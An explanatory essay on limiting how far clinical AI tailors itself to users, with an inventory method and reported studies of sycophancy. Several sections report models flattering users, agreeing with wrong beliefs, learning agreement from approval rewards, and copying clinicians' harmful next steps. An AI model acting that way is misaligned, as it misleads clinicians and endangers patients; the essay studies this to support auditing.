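# Limiting how far clinical AI adapts to its users, and auditing the effects on decisions and patients

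## The proposal to limit tailoring, and the distinctions it needs

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that helps doctors, nurses and other clinicians care for patients, using statistical patterns found in large amounts of past data. Much of it now runs inside the electronic health record, where a hospital keeps its notes, test results and prescriptions. Tailoring, which researchers and vendors also call customisation or personalisation, is any change that suits a tool's output to the person or unit using it, so two people using the same tool may get different outputs. For example, one doctor may receive short answers from the guidelines she prefers while a colleague receives long ones, and an intensive care unit may set its alarms to sound less often than those on the ward next door.

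In January 2025 Kristin Kostick-Quenet, a bioethicist at Baylor College of Medicine, published *A caution against customized AI in healthcare* in npj Digital Medicine. She proposed that hospitals, developers and policymakers limit tailoring, and that hospitals regularly audit its effects on clinical decisions and patients' health. She did not say where the limit should lie or what an audit should measure. Anyone acting on the proposal has to settle both, but first needs to know which tools and whose wishes it concerns.

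### Four kinds of clinical AI

A risk alert uses data in the record to calculate how likely a patient is to get worse in a particular way, such as by developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It warns staff when the probability passes a threshold. An image reader marks suspicious spots on X-rays and scans and estimates the chance that each one is cancer. Radiology accounts for nearly three-quarters of the more than 1,000 AI applications that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared for clinical use, according to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025).

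An AI scribe, which vendors call ambient AI, listens to the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts a note for the clinician to check. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), a study by Emory University researchers, found that 62.6% of the 2,784 US hospitals using Epic, the country's largest vendor of record systems, had adopted a scribe by June 2025. Hospitals counted as adopters if their parent health system had installed a scribe or was installing one, so the figure does not measure how many clinicians use one.

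Chat assistants are the newest of the four. They run on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes a reply to whatever a user types. In a hospital, the assistant usually searches the patient's record first and builds its answer from what it finds. Duke University's health system has one called Scout, which answers questions about a single patient and gives a citation for every claim. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Duke opened Scout to 8,306 provider accounts inside Epic on July 9, 2026, and that 1,768 people used it for the first time within 29 days, according to its logs. Commercial products are also being connected to patient records. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry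 data to ChatGPT* that hospitals could connect their Epic records to its healthcare product and, in some deployments, open ChatGPT within the patient's chart. The connection is read-only, according to Fierce Healthcare's *ChatGPT for Healthcare unveils new integrations with Epic, public health data sources*. Such an assistant can therefore affect a patient only through what a clinician does with its answer.

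An assistant can be widely used without much tailoring. Scout kept no memory between tasks during the period that Yeh and colleagues studied, although users could save and rerun a favourite request. Other tools adapt more to their users. For example, Epic's own scribe lets clinicians change the structure of their future notes by voice command, as TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live* describes.

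### Kostick-Quenet's argument

She begins by granting the case for tailoring, which is that clinicians trust and use a tool more when it suits them, and an unused tool can't help patients. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* asked vendors for versions of the scribe that fit their specialty and for controls to personalise its drafts.

Her next premise is that the information a clinician prefers to see may not be the information that best predicts disease. Suppose a physician has always judged infections by temperature and blood pressure and pays little attention to a certain blood test, but that test is the better early sign in the hospital's data. A tool that learns the physician's habits will move the test down the page or leave it out. The physician will find the tool clearer and more sensible, even though it has become less useful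 to her patients.

From these two premises she concludes that tailoring needs limits, and that hospitals need to check its effects on decisions and health. She argues for this without testing it, and the inference has a gap. Harm is possible if preferences *may* diverge from the best predictors, but a limit makes sense only if the harm is large enough to outweigh the benefit of extra use. If clinicians consult the untailored tool in a share *u* of cases and each consultation improves care by an average amount *v*, the average gain per case is *u* × *v*. Suppose tailoring raises use from 40% to 60% of cases. The tailored tool then does more good overall as long as each consultation keeps more than two-thirds of its former value. In these terms, Kostick-Quenet's worry is that *v* can fall a long way without anyone noticing, and in the worst case can fall below zero, because the tool hides a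 warning that the clinician would otherwise have looked for.

Justifying an audit requires less evidence than justifying a limit, since a hospital can have good reason to check something before it has reason to forbid it. *Use First, Trust Later?*, a study based on interviews with radiologists, describes how vendors adjust their tools on site after installation, with appointed "champions" and feedback loops. It independently concludes that hospital administrators should work with developers to monitor the biases that customisation introduces. The interviews show that such adjustments happen, but they do not measure any resulting bias.

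### Discovery and delivery

Kostick-Quenet separates two aims people have for medical AI. One is to discover knowledge, for example that some combination of signs predicts a disease. The other is to adapt the delivery of that knowledge to please the recipient. She objects to letting the second aim govern the first. Discoveries are most valuable when they are unexpected, and unexpected findings are the kind that a clinician's existing preferences would filter out.

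With a risk alert, it is fairly easy to keep the risk estimate separate from the threshold for sounding the alarm. The model calculates a 12% chance of sepsis, and a separate setting determines whether 12% is high enough to trigger the alarm. If a unit changes that setting, the estimate is still 12%, and anyone can look it up.

A language model has no such separation, because one process produces both the wording and the substance. Harvard Magazine reported an example from Isaac Kohane, who edits the journal NEJM AI. A researcher described to GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, a short boy with low growth hormone and no clear cause. The model recommended growth hormone when asked to take the view of a paediatric endocrinologist, but produced a scientific rationale for refusing treatment when asked to take the view of an insurance representative. The boy's details were the same both times.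 The example shows that an instruction about perspective can reverse the medical advice, though it is one written case with an older model, and assigning a role is cruder than adapting to a learned preference.

*Generative artificial intelligence–mediated confirmation bias in health information seeking* argues that earlier personalisation selected from existing material, whereas generative AI can write new material for each user that fits what that user already believes. The paper is about members of the public looking up health information for themselves. If its argument also holds for clinicians, a hospital that permits changes of style but not of content cannot rely on the software to apply that rule correctly. Somebody has to compare the tailored output with what the same tool produces on the same case when all user-specific settings, memory and history are removed.

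### User preference and patient values

So far, "preference" has meant user preference, which is what a clinician or other user wants from the tool's output, whether stated in settings or inferred from behaviour. Patient values are what a patient wants from care, such as how she weighs longer life against side effects. A rule against following preferences would be a bad one if it also covered patient values.

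For example, a woman with a borderline spot on a scan might say that, to her, one missed cancer would be as bad as ten needless biopsies. Her radiologist, after a year of false alarms, might want the image-reading tool to flag a spot only when it is almost certainly cancer. Both preferences concern the probability of cancer at which the tool recommends a follow-up.

Elementary decision theory gives the threshold for investigating that fits her. Let *p* be the probability of cancer, *M* the harm of missing it, and *F* the harm of a needless procedure. Leaving the spot alone has an expected harm of *pM*, and investigating has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*F*, assuming that investigation finds any cancer that is there. Investigating is better whenever *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). For this patient *M* is ten times *F*, so the threshold is 1/11, about 9%.

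The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out the values that a default threshold implies. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, uses a threshold of 80% to illustrate how current devices work. By the formula, 80% is right only for someone who thinks a needless procedure is four times as bad as a missed cancer, and few patients would say that. According to the article, programmers often set the threshold, and the doctor may see neither the threshold nor the probability behind the recommendation.

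In Nature Medicine, the ethicist Kathleen Creel and her co-authors argued that AI should follow patient values. Their main reason is that every threshold weighs one kind of error against the other, and since patients bear the consequences of both and differ from one another, each patient should decide how to weigh them. They considered three designs. In the first, which they take to be the status quo, the tool applies one fixed threshold to everybody. In the second, the tool sets a personal threshold based on the patient's attitude to risk. In the third, which they recommend, the tool reports the probability and the doctor, knowing what the patient wants, decides what to do. They propose that patients fill in a short questionnaire before the examination. Patient focus groups at Stanford and Washington University rejected both designs that left the doctor out. This is evidence about what patients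 find acceptable, but no trial here has shown that the third design leads to better care.

The weak point of the third design is that it relies on the doctor to convey the patient's values, and she has preferences of her own. *Unlikely Storyteller*, a comparison of medical advice from clinicians and language models, found that clinicians took the patient's preferences into account in 15.0% of their replies, compared with 20.6% for a model without special instructions and 54.2% for one with a prompt designed to elicit narrative advice. These percentages describe the content of the replies, not patients' later choices, but they suggest that clinicians left to their own discretion may not take patients' values into account.

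A hospital cannot judge a setting from its value alone, so it needs a record of whose wish each setting reflects. A 9% threshold suits the woman in the example, but it would be a mistake for a radiologist to apply it by default to patients who dread surgery more than a late diagnosis.

### Sycophancy and automation bias

A tool that adapts to its user could do harm through sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated or inferred view whether or not that view is correct. If a doctor's question includes the words "probably reflux", a sycophantic assistant will lean towards reflux even when the patient's record suggests a heart problem.

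Automation bias is a person's tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. A doctor shows it when she gives up a correct diagnosis because the screen displays a different one.

The first is a fault in the model and the second a fault in the person, and they can reinforce each other. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* describes how a clinician's mistaken first guess steers the model, whose confident answer then seems to confirm the guess. The clinician takes this answer for an independent second opinion when it repeats her own. The paper suggests first describing the case to the model in neutral terms, and recording both judgements before sharing a candidate diagnosis, but it offers these safeguards as hypotheses. Typing a working diagnosis into the question is enough to start the loop, even with no tailoring switched on, so a limit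 that covered only the settings menu would not prevent it.

Tools that give recommendations unprompted carry a different risk. A clinician who types a question to a chatbot at least has to decide which features of the case matter. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians’ interactions with AI* argues that software inside the patient record can deliver a recommendation without that effort, and might cut short the thinking that goes with it. This claim, too, is based on reasoning about how people work rather than on measurement.

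### What the proposal leaves open

Kostick-Quenet offers no measure of tailoring. Counting the settings a user has changed would be easy but nearly worthless, because one suppressed warning may matter more than ten layout changes. A useful measure has to capture how far the tailored output differs from the untailored version in ways that could alter a decision. Without a measure, nobody can set a threshold for tailoring, so a hospital committee has no specific limit to approve or refuse.

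The third gap is a lack of evidence. Kostick-Quenet concedes that the harm from tailored medical AI is not yet known, so her proposal is precautionary. *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems*, a review of interview-based and similar research, suggests that a design clinicians can customise may help protect their autonomy, and a strict limit would give up some of that protection. One reason for precaution is that this kind of harm would be hard for clinicians to notice, because those who see only the tailored output have nothing to compare it with.

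The direction of tailoring's effect is also hard to predict. In 2024 Kohane wrote 1,000 simulated patient cases, chose 200 pairs from them, decided which patient in each pair should come first, and gave three language models the same choices. He then showed the models samples of his decisions as a guide, which is a simple form of tailoring. Harvard Magazine reports that GPT-4 moved closer to his judgement and became more consistent, while Claude, made by Anthropic, moved further from both his judgement and its own earlier answers. The test relied on one man's judgement and invented patients, and newer models have replaced the ones he used. Still, the opposite effects on GPT-4 and Claude are a reason to test each tool separately.

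Studies of hospital deployments have not filled this gap because they addressed other questions. Yeh and colleagues excluded clinical outcomes from their study of Scout. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025) did the same in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, which followed a chat assistant through five months, 1,028 users and 14,910 conversations at a Brussels university hospital. That assistant receives the clinician's name and role with every question, so it could tailor its answers, but the study did not test whether they varied with either. Users also sent less feedback once the assistant moved from pilot to routine use, so a hospital that relies on complaints may receive very few. OpenAI reports that, across 4,363 ratings, physicians rated 99.1% of ChatGPT's responses safe when it worked with connected records. However, the company does not report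 how answers with a user's own settings and history compare with answers without them, and Kostick-Quenet's proposal depends on that comparison.

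## List every way a tool adapts to its users

To produce the untailored version of a tool, a hospital has to list every mechanism that makes the tool's output suit particular users or units, so that it knows what to remove. Most people would look first in the settings menu, but a tool can also adapt through saved memories, patterns in what its users click on, and the training of the underlying model.

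The inventory records what each mechanism changes. A change of form affects wording, length or layout but keeps the same information on the page. A change of selection affects which information appears, and a change of order affects what comes first. A change of threshold affects how high a probability must be before the tool raises an alarm or marks a spot. A change of clinical content affects the estimate, diagnosis or recommendation itself. One mechanism often makes several of these changes. For example, an instruction to keep answers under 80 words changes both form and selection, because shortening a 300-word answer that much means leaving information out.

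### Taking the inventory

1. List the tools, including any the hospital never bought. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* gives verified US clinicians a free individual account with memory and custom chatbots, and they can open one even if their hospital has its own OpenAI workspace. OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinical questions from the medical literature, offered only personal accounts in late 2025, according to CU Anschutz Library at the University of Colorado. The hospital will mostly learn of such accounts by asking staff.
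2. Ask each vendor what it fixed before installation, what the hospital, a unit and an individual can each change, and what the software infers from behaviour.
3. Export the values now in force and count the users who have each one. A list of possible settings does not show which ones people use.
4. Put one invented case through several working accounts and through a new account with no history. If the outputs differ in a way that no listed setting explains, the list is missing a mechanism. A language model can answer the same question differently on each run, so repeat the question several times before blaming tailoring.
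5. Record how each mechanism works, what it changes, who controls it, whether the user can see it, and whether it reflects user preference or patient values. Add the date and the model version, and go through the list again when the vendor changes either the model or the product.

The vendor's choices before installation belong on the list because a hospital may be unable to reverse them. In *It depends*, Zając, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tried out mock-ups and prototypes of an X-ray reader with 13 radiologists at seven sites in Denmark and Kenya. They concluded that developers must fit the AI's tasks, medical focus, decision threshold and explanations to the site. They also pointed out that developers' early assumptions about where a tool will be used shape its training data, and no settings menu can undo those assumptions later. The design sessions did not measure effects on patients.

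### Settings that somebody chooses

A display or note template sets which headings the software fills and how. OpenEvidence lets clinicians match the notes from its visit-recording tool to their documentation style with detailed templates and instructions. OpenAI's hospital product lets teams share templates for documentation and patient letters. Templates change the form of a note, and they also change which facts it includes whenever the conversation covers something that has no heading. The clinician can see the template, but she will notice a missing fact only if she remembers the patient mentioning it.

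Kostick-Quenet describes much deeper adaptation. She writes that the imaging tools Aidoc and PathAI mirror how individual radiologists prioritise cases and highlight abnormalities, and that DeepScribe, an AI scribe, can adapt to a physician's terminology, preferred level of detail and priorities. She cites no product documentation for these claims, so an inventory should list them as questions for the vendors until they answer in writing.

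The effects of alert thresholds and muting are easy to miss. Raising a unit's threshold removes the alarms that fall between the old value and the new one. Muting stops alarms for a period after somebody dismisses one. Suppose a ward's sepsis alert sounds at 10% and a dismissal mutes it for twelve hours. At noon a patient's estimated risk is 11%, and somebody dismisses the alarm. If the risk reaches 40% by six, nobody gets a second alarm, even though the software has calculated the 40% correctly. A unit lead or an administrator usually controls both settings. The nurse at the bedside may see neither, in which case she can't tell whether an alarm was suppressed or the patient is at low risk.

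Source filters determine which evidence an assistant can use. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare*, the software picks sources for each question automatically, and users cannot set a filter. Administrators can limit clinical search to certain groups of staff and connect the hospital's own policies so that answers reflect them. Two colleagues with different permissions could therefore get answers based on different evidence. An outside organisation's priorities can also affect which evidence is used. AJMC (2026), a managed care journal, published the announcement that OneOncology, a network of cancer practices, would build OpenEvidence into its workflow alongside its own treatment pathways. A hospital with such an arrangement should ask whether the pathways change which studies an answer cites.

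Source filters change selection and order, and they change clinical content when guidelines disagree. Citations make the filters partly visible. The feature announced in OpenEvidence's *Why Was This Source Cited?* marks references that are highly relevant, new, or from top journals. These labels show why a source was included, but not what the software left out.

A standing instruction is text that the software adds to a user's questions to save her retyping it. In April 2026 OpenEvidence introduced a version called Dotflows. A clinician writes a command once, then calls it up by typing a full stop in the search bar or makes it the default for all her queries. She can also use commands that other clinicians have shared, so an instruction may reflect the habits of someone who has never worked at her hospital. The company suggests using Dotflows for response style and for "pre-defining recurring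 clinical context". Style instructions mostly affect the form of an answer. Clinical context, such as a line stating that most of the user's patients are young athletes, can change the diagnosis the assistant suggests for a patient who is not a young athlete.

Kostick-Quenet wrote that OpenEvidence aligns its output with patterns in a clinician's queries and preferred sources, which would mean that the software infers preferences. With Dotflows, the clinician writes the preferences down, so they are easier to list and remove, though a clinician who set a default months ago may have forgotten it.

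### Memory and learned rankings

Memory carries information from earlier conversations into new ones. The software can resend the old conversations or condense them into a short profile of the user that it places before each question. OpenAI turns "improved memory" off by default in its hospital product. The agreement that lets a US hospital share patient data with a vendor doesn't cover this feature, so staff must not enter patient data while using it. OpenAI's accounts for individual clinicians come with memory. Users may be able to read what the software has stored about them and still not know which detail shaped a given answer.

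The best evidence on how memory changes a model's answers comes from outside medicine. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between 38 US college students and GPT 4.1 Mini, with an average of 90 questions per student. They gave five models ten accounts of everyday conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. Each account ended with a question about whether the narrator was wrong, and the researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it suggested the narrator was not at fault at all.

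Without any history, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic answers 30% of the time. Adding a student's memory profile raised the rate by an estimated 45 percentage points. The rise was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. In the three models whose rates rose, raw conversations had a much smaller effect than profiles, between 2 and 12 points. For Llama 4 Scout, raw conversations raised the rate by 25 points, while profiles made no significant difference. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise that came with the profile may have mattered more than the profile's facts.

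In a second test, on political explanations, two models' answers moved towards a student's views only when the model had correctly inferred those views. Neither test involved a clinical question, and the researchers had to build the memory profiles themselves because companies do not open their memory features to outside testing.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested the effect of profiles in a simulation with invented users. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages, each containing a claim whose validity they had labelled in advance, and counted only agreement with claims that called for correction. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the matching user directly before the message raised this inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus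 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The increase was no smaller for high-stakes claims than for medium-stakes ones. A profile of a different user made little difference, so the extra text alone does not explain the result.

The total rise fell to 2.42 points when a long technical conversation separated the profile from the message. An inventory entry that reads "memory: on" is therefore too coarse. The entry should state what the software stores, where it places this relative to the question, and whether the vendor adds an instruction to personalise. The Brussels assistant that receives a clinician's name and role with every question already has a small profile of this kind, and nobody would find it by looking through a settings menu.

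A tool can learn to rank items from clicks alone, without any text from the user. The software counts what the user opens, infers what she wants, and moves those items up. In an invented example, a physician pays little attention to a blood test, though it is the better early sign of infection. When her summary lists the test fourth, she opens it in 10% of cases. The software then moves it to eighth place, below the visible part of the screen, and she opens it in 2%. The next update treats the drop as further evidence that she doesn't want the test, although much of the drop came from the new position. The reordering has therefore also changed which results she sees. The vendor's software controls the ranking, but the physician is likely to read the order as a judgement of importance. So far, the case against such rankings in hospitals rests on reasoning about how they work.

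### How training on approval teaches agreement

A tool can also adapt to its users as a group, before any hospital installs it. In the last stage of building a language model, developers have the model write answers, score them, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), these scores, called reward signals, measure, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

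A simple example with two signals shows how this can teach agreement. Suppose the reward for an answer is *wC* + (1 − *w*)*A*, where *C* is its correctness score, *A* is its user approval score, and *w* is the weight on correctness. A user has stated a wrong belief. An answer that corrects her scores 0.2 higher on correctness, a modest gap because graders miss some errors. An answer that agrees with her scores 0.3 higher on approval. Training favours the correction only if 0.2*w* is greater than 0.3(1 − *w*), so *w* must exceed 0.6. If the developer lowers *w* from 0.7 to 0.5, the model starts to learn agreement, even though nobody intended this and the users' tastes have not changed.

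OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28 because it flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that memory made the problem worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Its standard tests had looked good and trial users had liked the update, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. This is OpenAI's own account of a failure in a consumer product, and it does not isolate the effect of the ratings. Part of the remedy in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* was to offer users more personalisation, which would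 give a hospital more adaptations to list.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only weak support for the common view, shared by *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, that sycophancy is a by-product of training on human feedback. They examined three public datasets in which people compared pairs of answers. People more often preferred the more agreeable answer, but the margins were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, ties were the most common result, and the preference was often strongest where the user was right. The preference also depended on who was judging. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the margin in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to capture diverse values.

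Developers increasingly use another AI model as the judge, and its written instructions can accidentally lead it to reward agreement. When the Meta researchers had a model write a grading guide for "supportiveness", the guide favored answers that validated the user's views. They then trained a small model on guides for 20 values they expected to cause this. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when they trained it on guides for the opposite values. Among guides for 20 randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

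Preference training can also reduce sycophancy if the preferred answers correct the user. *TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) trained models for autism therapy on pairs of replies in which the preferred one did not go along with a child's mistake. In a test on 182 written dialogues, the share of non-sycophantic replies was about 91%, compared with about 62% after ordinary fine-tuning. A hospital should therefore ask its vendor whose ratings shaped the model and what the raters were told to prefer.

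Approval may also have an indirect effect, if users reward a friendly manner and that manner affects the substance of the answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a warmer manner affects accuracy. They rewrote the answers in a set of real conversations to sound warmer while aiming to keep the content, then trained five models on the result. The warm models' error rate was on average 7.43 percentage points higher than the originals', and 8.6 points higher on MedQA, a set of medical questions. When the user's message included a wrong belief, the gap was 11 points. Training three of the models on cold, direct rewrites of the same answers caused no comparable loss of accuracy, so the training process itself was not the cause.

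The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, so a vendor's scores on such tests would not reveal the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues also tried instructing models to be warm, which had similar but smaller and less consistent effects. The study used written test questions and no patients, but its results are reason enough to list a standing instruction about tone as a possible change to clinical content as well as a change to form.

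OpenAI says it does not train its models on content from either of its healthcare products, so clinicians who use them do not change the model through what they type. Training on other people's approval may still have shaped it. Removing a user's settings, memory and history does not undo that training, so the tailored and untailored versions share any tendency to agree with users that it produced, and comparing them can miss that tendency. The inventory therefore records the model version, which lets the hospital compare one version with the next.

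### A filled-in inventory

The table below describes an invented hospital where 600 people use a chat assistant and every ward has a sepsis alert. The assistant's settings are based on features that vendors document. The alert's settings are of a typical kind, but their details are made up. One entry, the patient's recorded wishes, reflects the patient's values, so the hospital marks it to keep anyone from removing it along with the user preferences. Personal accounts have their own row because the hospital cannot export their settings or switch them off.

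| Tool and mechanism | What is in force | What it changes | Who controls it | Can the user see it? | Whose wish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant: note template | Discharge summary with six headings, shared by the medical wards | Form, selection | Head of medicine | Template yes, omitted facts no | User preference |
| Assistant: source filter | Hospital antibiotic policy first, then published guidelines | Selection, order, sometimes content | Pharmacy committee | Cited sources yes, excluded ones no | Hospital policy |
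| Assistant: standing instructions | 140 users have one; most ask for brevity, nine name a favoured drug | Form, selection, content | Each user | Yes, but easily forgotten | User preference |
| Assistant: patient's recorded wishes | Added to every question about that patient | Content | Patient, through the clinician who records them | Yes | Patient values |
| Assistant: memory | Off | Nothing at present | Administrator | Yes | None |
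| Assistant: training on approval | Model version and date on file; vendor has not said whose ratings it used | Content, for all users | Vendor | No | Users in general |
| Personal chatbot accounts | 35 clinicians report having one, most with memory on | Form, selection, content | Each user | Stored memories partly, their effect no | User preference |
| Sepsis alert: threshold | 6% on the wards, 10% in intensive care | Threshold | Unit leads | No | User preference |
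| Sepsis alert: muting | 12 hours after a dismissal | Selection of alarms | Administrator | Only to the person who dismissed the alarm | User preference |
| Sepsis alert: learned ranking | List of contributing signs, reordered monthly by clicks | Order, then selection | Vendor's software | No | User preference, inferred |

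## Weigh the harm: what happens when the AI follows the clinician

An inventory shows where a tool can follow its user, but not how much harm this does. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers compare a model's answers to a case with and without somebody's opinion about it. These experiments use written cases or simulated conversations. They measure the model's answers and sometimes doctors' decisions, but never patients' health.

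### A doctor's opinion changes the model's answer

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, removed the doctors' reasoning and the final diagnosis from 61 case reports in the New England Journal of Medicine. They gave the remaining patient descriptions to 21 variants of eight models. Variants of the same model differed in how much they reasoned before answering. Each variant produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses and a list of next steps, such as scans and blood tests.

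Every variant answered every case under three conditions. In the first, it saw only the case. In the second, it also saw an expert's next steps and list of diagnoses, which included the correct one. In the third, the misleading condition, the researchers removed the correct diagnosis from the list and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might propose. The researchers instructed the model to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician. They ran each combination 20 times.

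In all 21 variants, expert input raised the share of answers that listed the correct diagnosis, by 20.4 percentage points on average. Misleading input lowered it by 5.4 points on average. The drop was statistically significant in 14 variants and ranged from zero for one variant of Gemini 3 Pro to 29.8 points for GPT-4o. More reasoning reduced GPT-5's loss from 10.4 points with no reasoning to between 1.7 and 4.4 at higher settings, but made no consistent difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

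The average gain is nearly four times the average loss, but this ratio overstates the case for showing the model the doctor's opinion, because part of the gain is the model repeating the expert's list. That list already contained the answer, so a model that copied it would score well without telling the doctor anything new. Lopez and colleagues could not separate copying from better reasoning. A doctor needs a second opinion most when her own list lacks the right diagnosis, and then only the loss applies.

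They define "content steering" as a model copying a clinician's diagnoses or plans into its own output, beyond what it would have produced alone. To measure it, they counted how many of the clinician's items appeared in the model's answer and subtracted the number that appeared when the model saw only the case, since a good model and a good doctor will often agree anyway. The share of answers with at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%, and the share with at least three of the expert's next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. Steering is harder for a doctor to notice than a sycophantic model telling her she is right, because her own ideas come back to her as the result of a separate analysis.

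In the earlier example of a tool whose use rose by half, tailoring had a net benefit as long as each consultation kept more than two-thirds of its value. Suppose that, for a doctor who has missed the diagnosis, the value of a consultation is proportional to the model's chance of listing it. Misleading input cut that chance from 75.5% to 65.1% for GPT-5 without reasoning, which leaves 86% of the value. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 95%. GPT-4o probably kept less than two-thirds, because to keep that much it would have had to list the correct diagnosis in at least 89% of answers when working alone, and even GPT-5 at its best reached only 82.5%. On diagnosis alone, the harm would justify a limit for some models but not for others.

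### Repeating harmful next steps

The harm extends beyond diagnosis because the misleading input also contained 246 next steps that could hurt the patient. Clinicians graded each step by the worst harm it could plausibly cause, using World Health Organization definitions that range from mild harm to death. The table gives the percentage of these steps that a model repeated in at least one of its 20 answers. The last row counts only steps that appeared in more than half of the answers.

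| | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.8 | 87.9 | 90.2 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 59.3 | 48.5 | 37.7 | 25.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 39.0 | 34.3 | 31.1 | 11.1 |
| Average of all 21 variants | 58.4 | 54.6 | 41.0 | 32.1 |
| Average after majority filter | 21.8 | 23.0 | 9.7 | 5.3 |

In 14 of the 21 variants, repetition fell steadily as the potential harm rose. With GPT-4o, it barely fell. The figures for the deadliest steps are the least certain because they appear to be based on only 27 steps, so a single step changes a percentage by almost four points.

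The last row shows the results of a majority filter, which runs the same question 20 times and keeps only the next steps that appear in more than half of the answers. It kept 73.1% of the expert's helpful steps, so a hospital that used it would also lose some good advice.

For a doctor who asks only once, filtering helps less than the table suggests. A harmful step with a 10% chance of appearing in any one answer has an 88% chance of appearing at least once in 20, so the unfiltered rows usually count it, even though she would probably not have seen it. The majority filter almost always removes such occasional errors. But a harmful step that appears in 70% of answers passes the filter about 95% of the time, so filtering makes her more likely to see it. GPT-4o still repeated 29.6% of the deadliest steps after filtering.

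Changing the instructions is easier. Lopez and colleagues tried this on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They told the model that its user was an inexperienced clinician prone to errors, added a statement before the doctor's input that began "I am not confident in my reasoning", or did both. These changes recovered the correct diagnoses lost to misleading input and preserved the gain from expert input. However, they did little to return the correct diagnosis to first place for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

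The share of harmful steps that the three models repeated in more than half of their answers fell from 23.2% to 2.8% for mild harm, from 24.2% to 1.2% for moderate harm and from 7.7% to 0.5% for severe harm. For the deadliest steps, the share fell only slightly, from 3.7% to 2.9%. GPT-5 still repeated between 37.0% and 51.9% of these deadliest steps at least once, compared with 40.7% under the ordinary instructions.

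Doctors who are wrong but confident most need this protection, and they are unlikely to say they are uncertain. But a hospital could have the software add the statement of uncertainty to every question that contains a clinician's opinion, since the statement did not reduce the benefit of expert input.

### Corrigibility and resilience

To study how models respond when a doctor disputes their answer, Lopez and colleagues asked each model to choose a final diagnosis from its list, then challenged the choice. If the model had chosen wrongly, they argued for the correct diagnosis and measured its corrigibility, the share of these cases in which it switched. If it had chosen correctly, they argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis and measured its resilience, the share in which it kept the correct one.

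A good colleague would score high on both corrigibility and resilience, but most of the models that scored high on one scored low on the other. A likely reason is that a model that can't judge arguments switches with the same probability *s* whether the clinician is right or wrong. Its corrigibility is then *s* and its resilience is 1 − *s*, so the two add up to 100%. Any excess over 100% roughly measures how well a model tells good arguments from bad ones, though only roughly, because the two rates come from different cases.

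| Model | Corrigibility (%) | Resilience (%) | Excess over 100 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4 | 54.3 | 40.7 |
| GPT-5, most reasoning | 26.3 | 93.8 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3 80B, reasoning | 11.9 | 93.4 | 5.3 |

GPT-4o gave up a correct diagnosis nearly every time, so its agreement is almost no evidence that a diagnosis is right. Reasoning made GPT-5 much less likely to do so, but also made it reject most correct arguments, and the excess halved.

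Which version of GPT-5 is better depends on how often the doctor is right when she and the model disagree. Based on the figures in the table, the version without reasoning ends up with the correct diagnosis more often if she is right in more than about 40% of disagreements. But a doctor who is right already has the diagnosis, so a model that keeps disagreeing harms her patient only if she adopts its answer. If she is wrong and the model switches to her diagnosis, she loses a warning that could have led her to reconsider. Resilience should therefore count for more than corrigibility in a tool that serves as a second opinion.

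Whether the doctor gave reasons also mattered, and the effect differed between models. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the doctor gave reasons for a plausible wrong one, and in 16.5% when she merely asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so less often when she gave reasons (42.9%) than when she didn't (73.9%). A hospital that taught its staff to explain their reasoning to the software, or to leave it out, would therefore reduce these errors with one model and increase them with the other.

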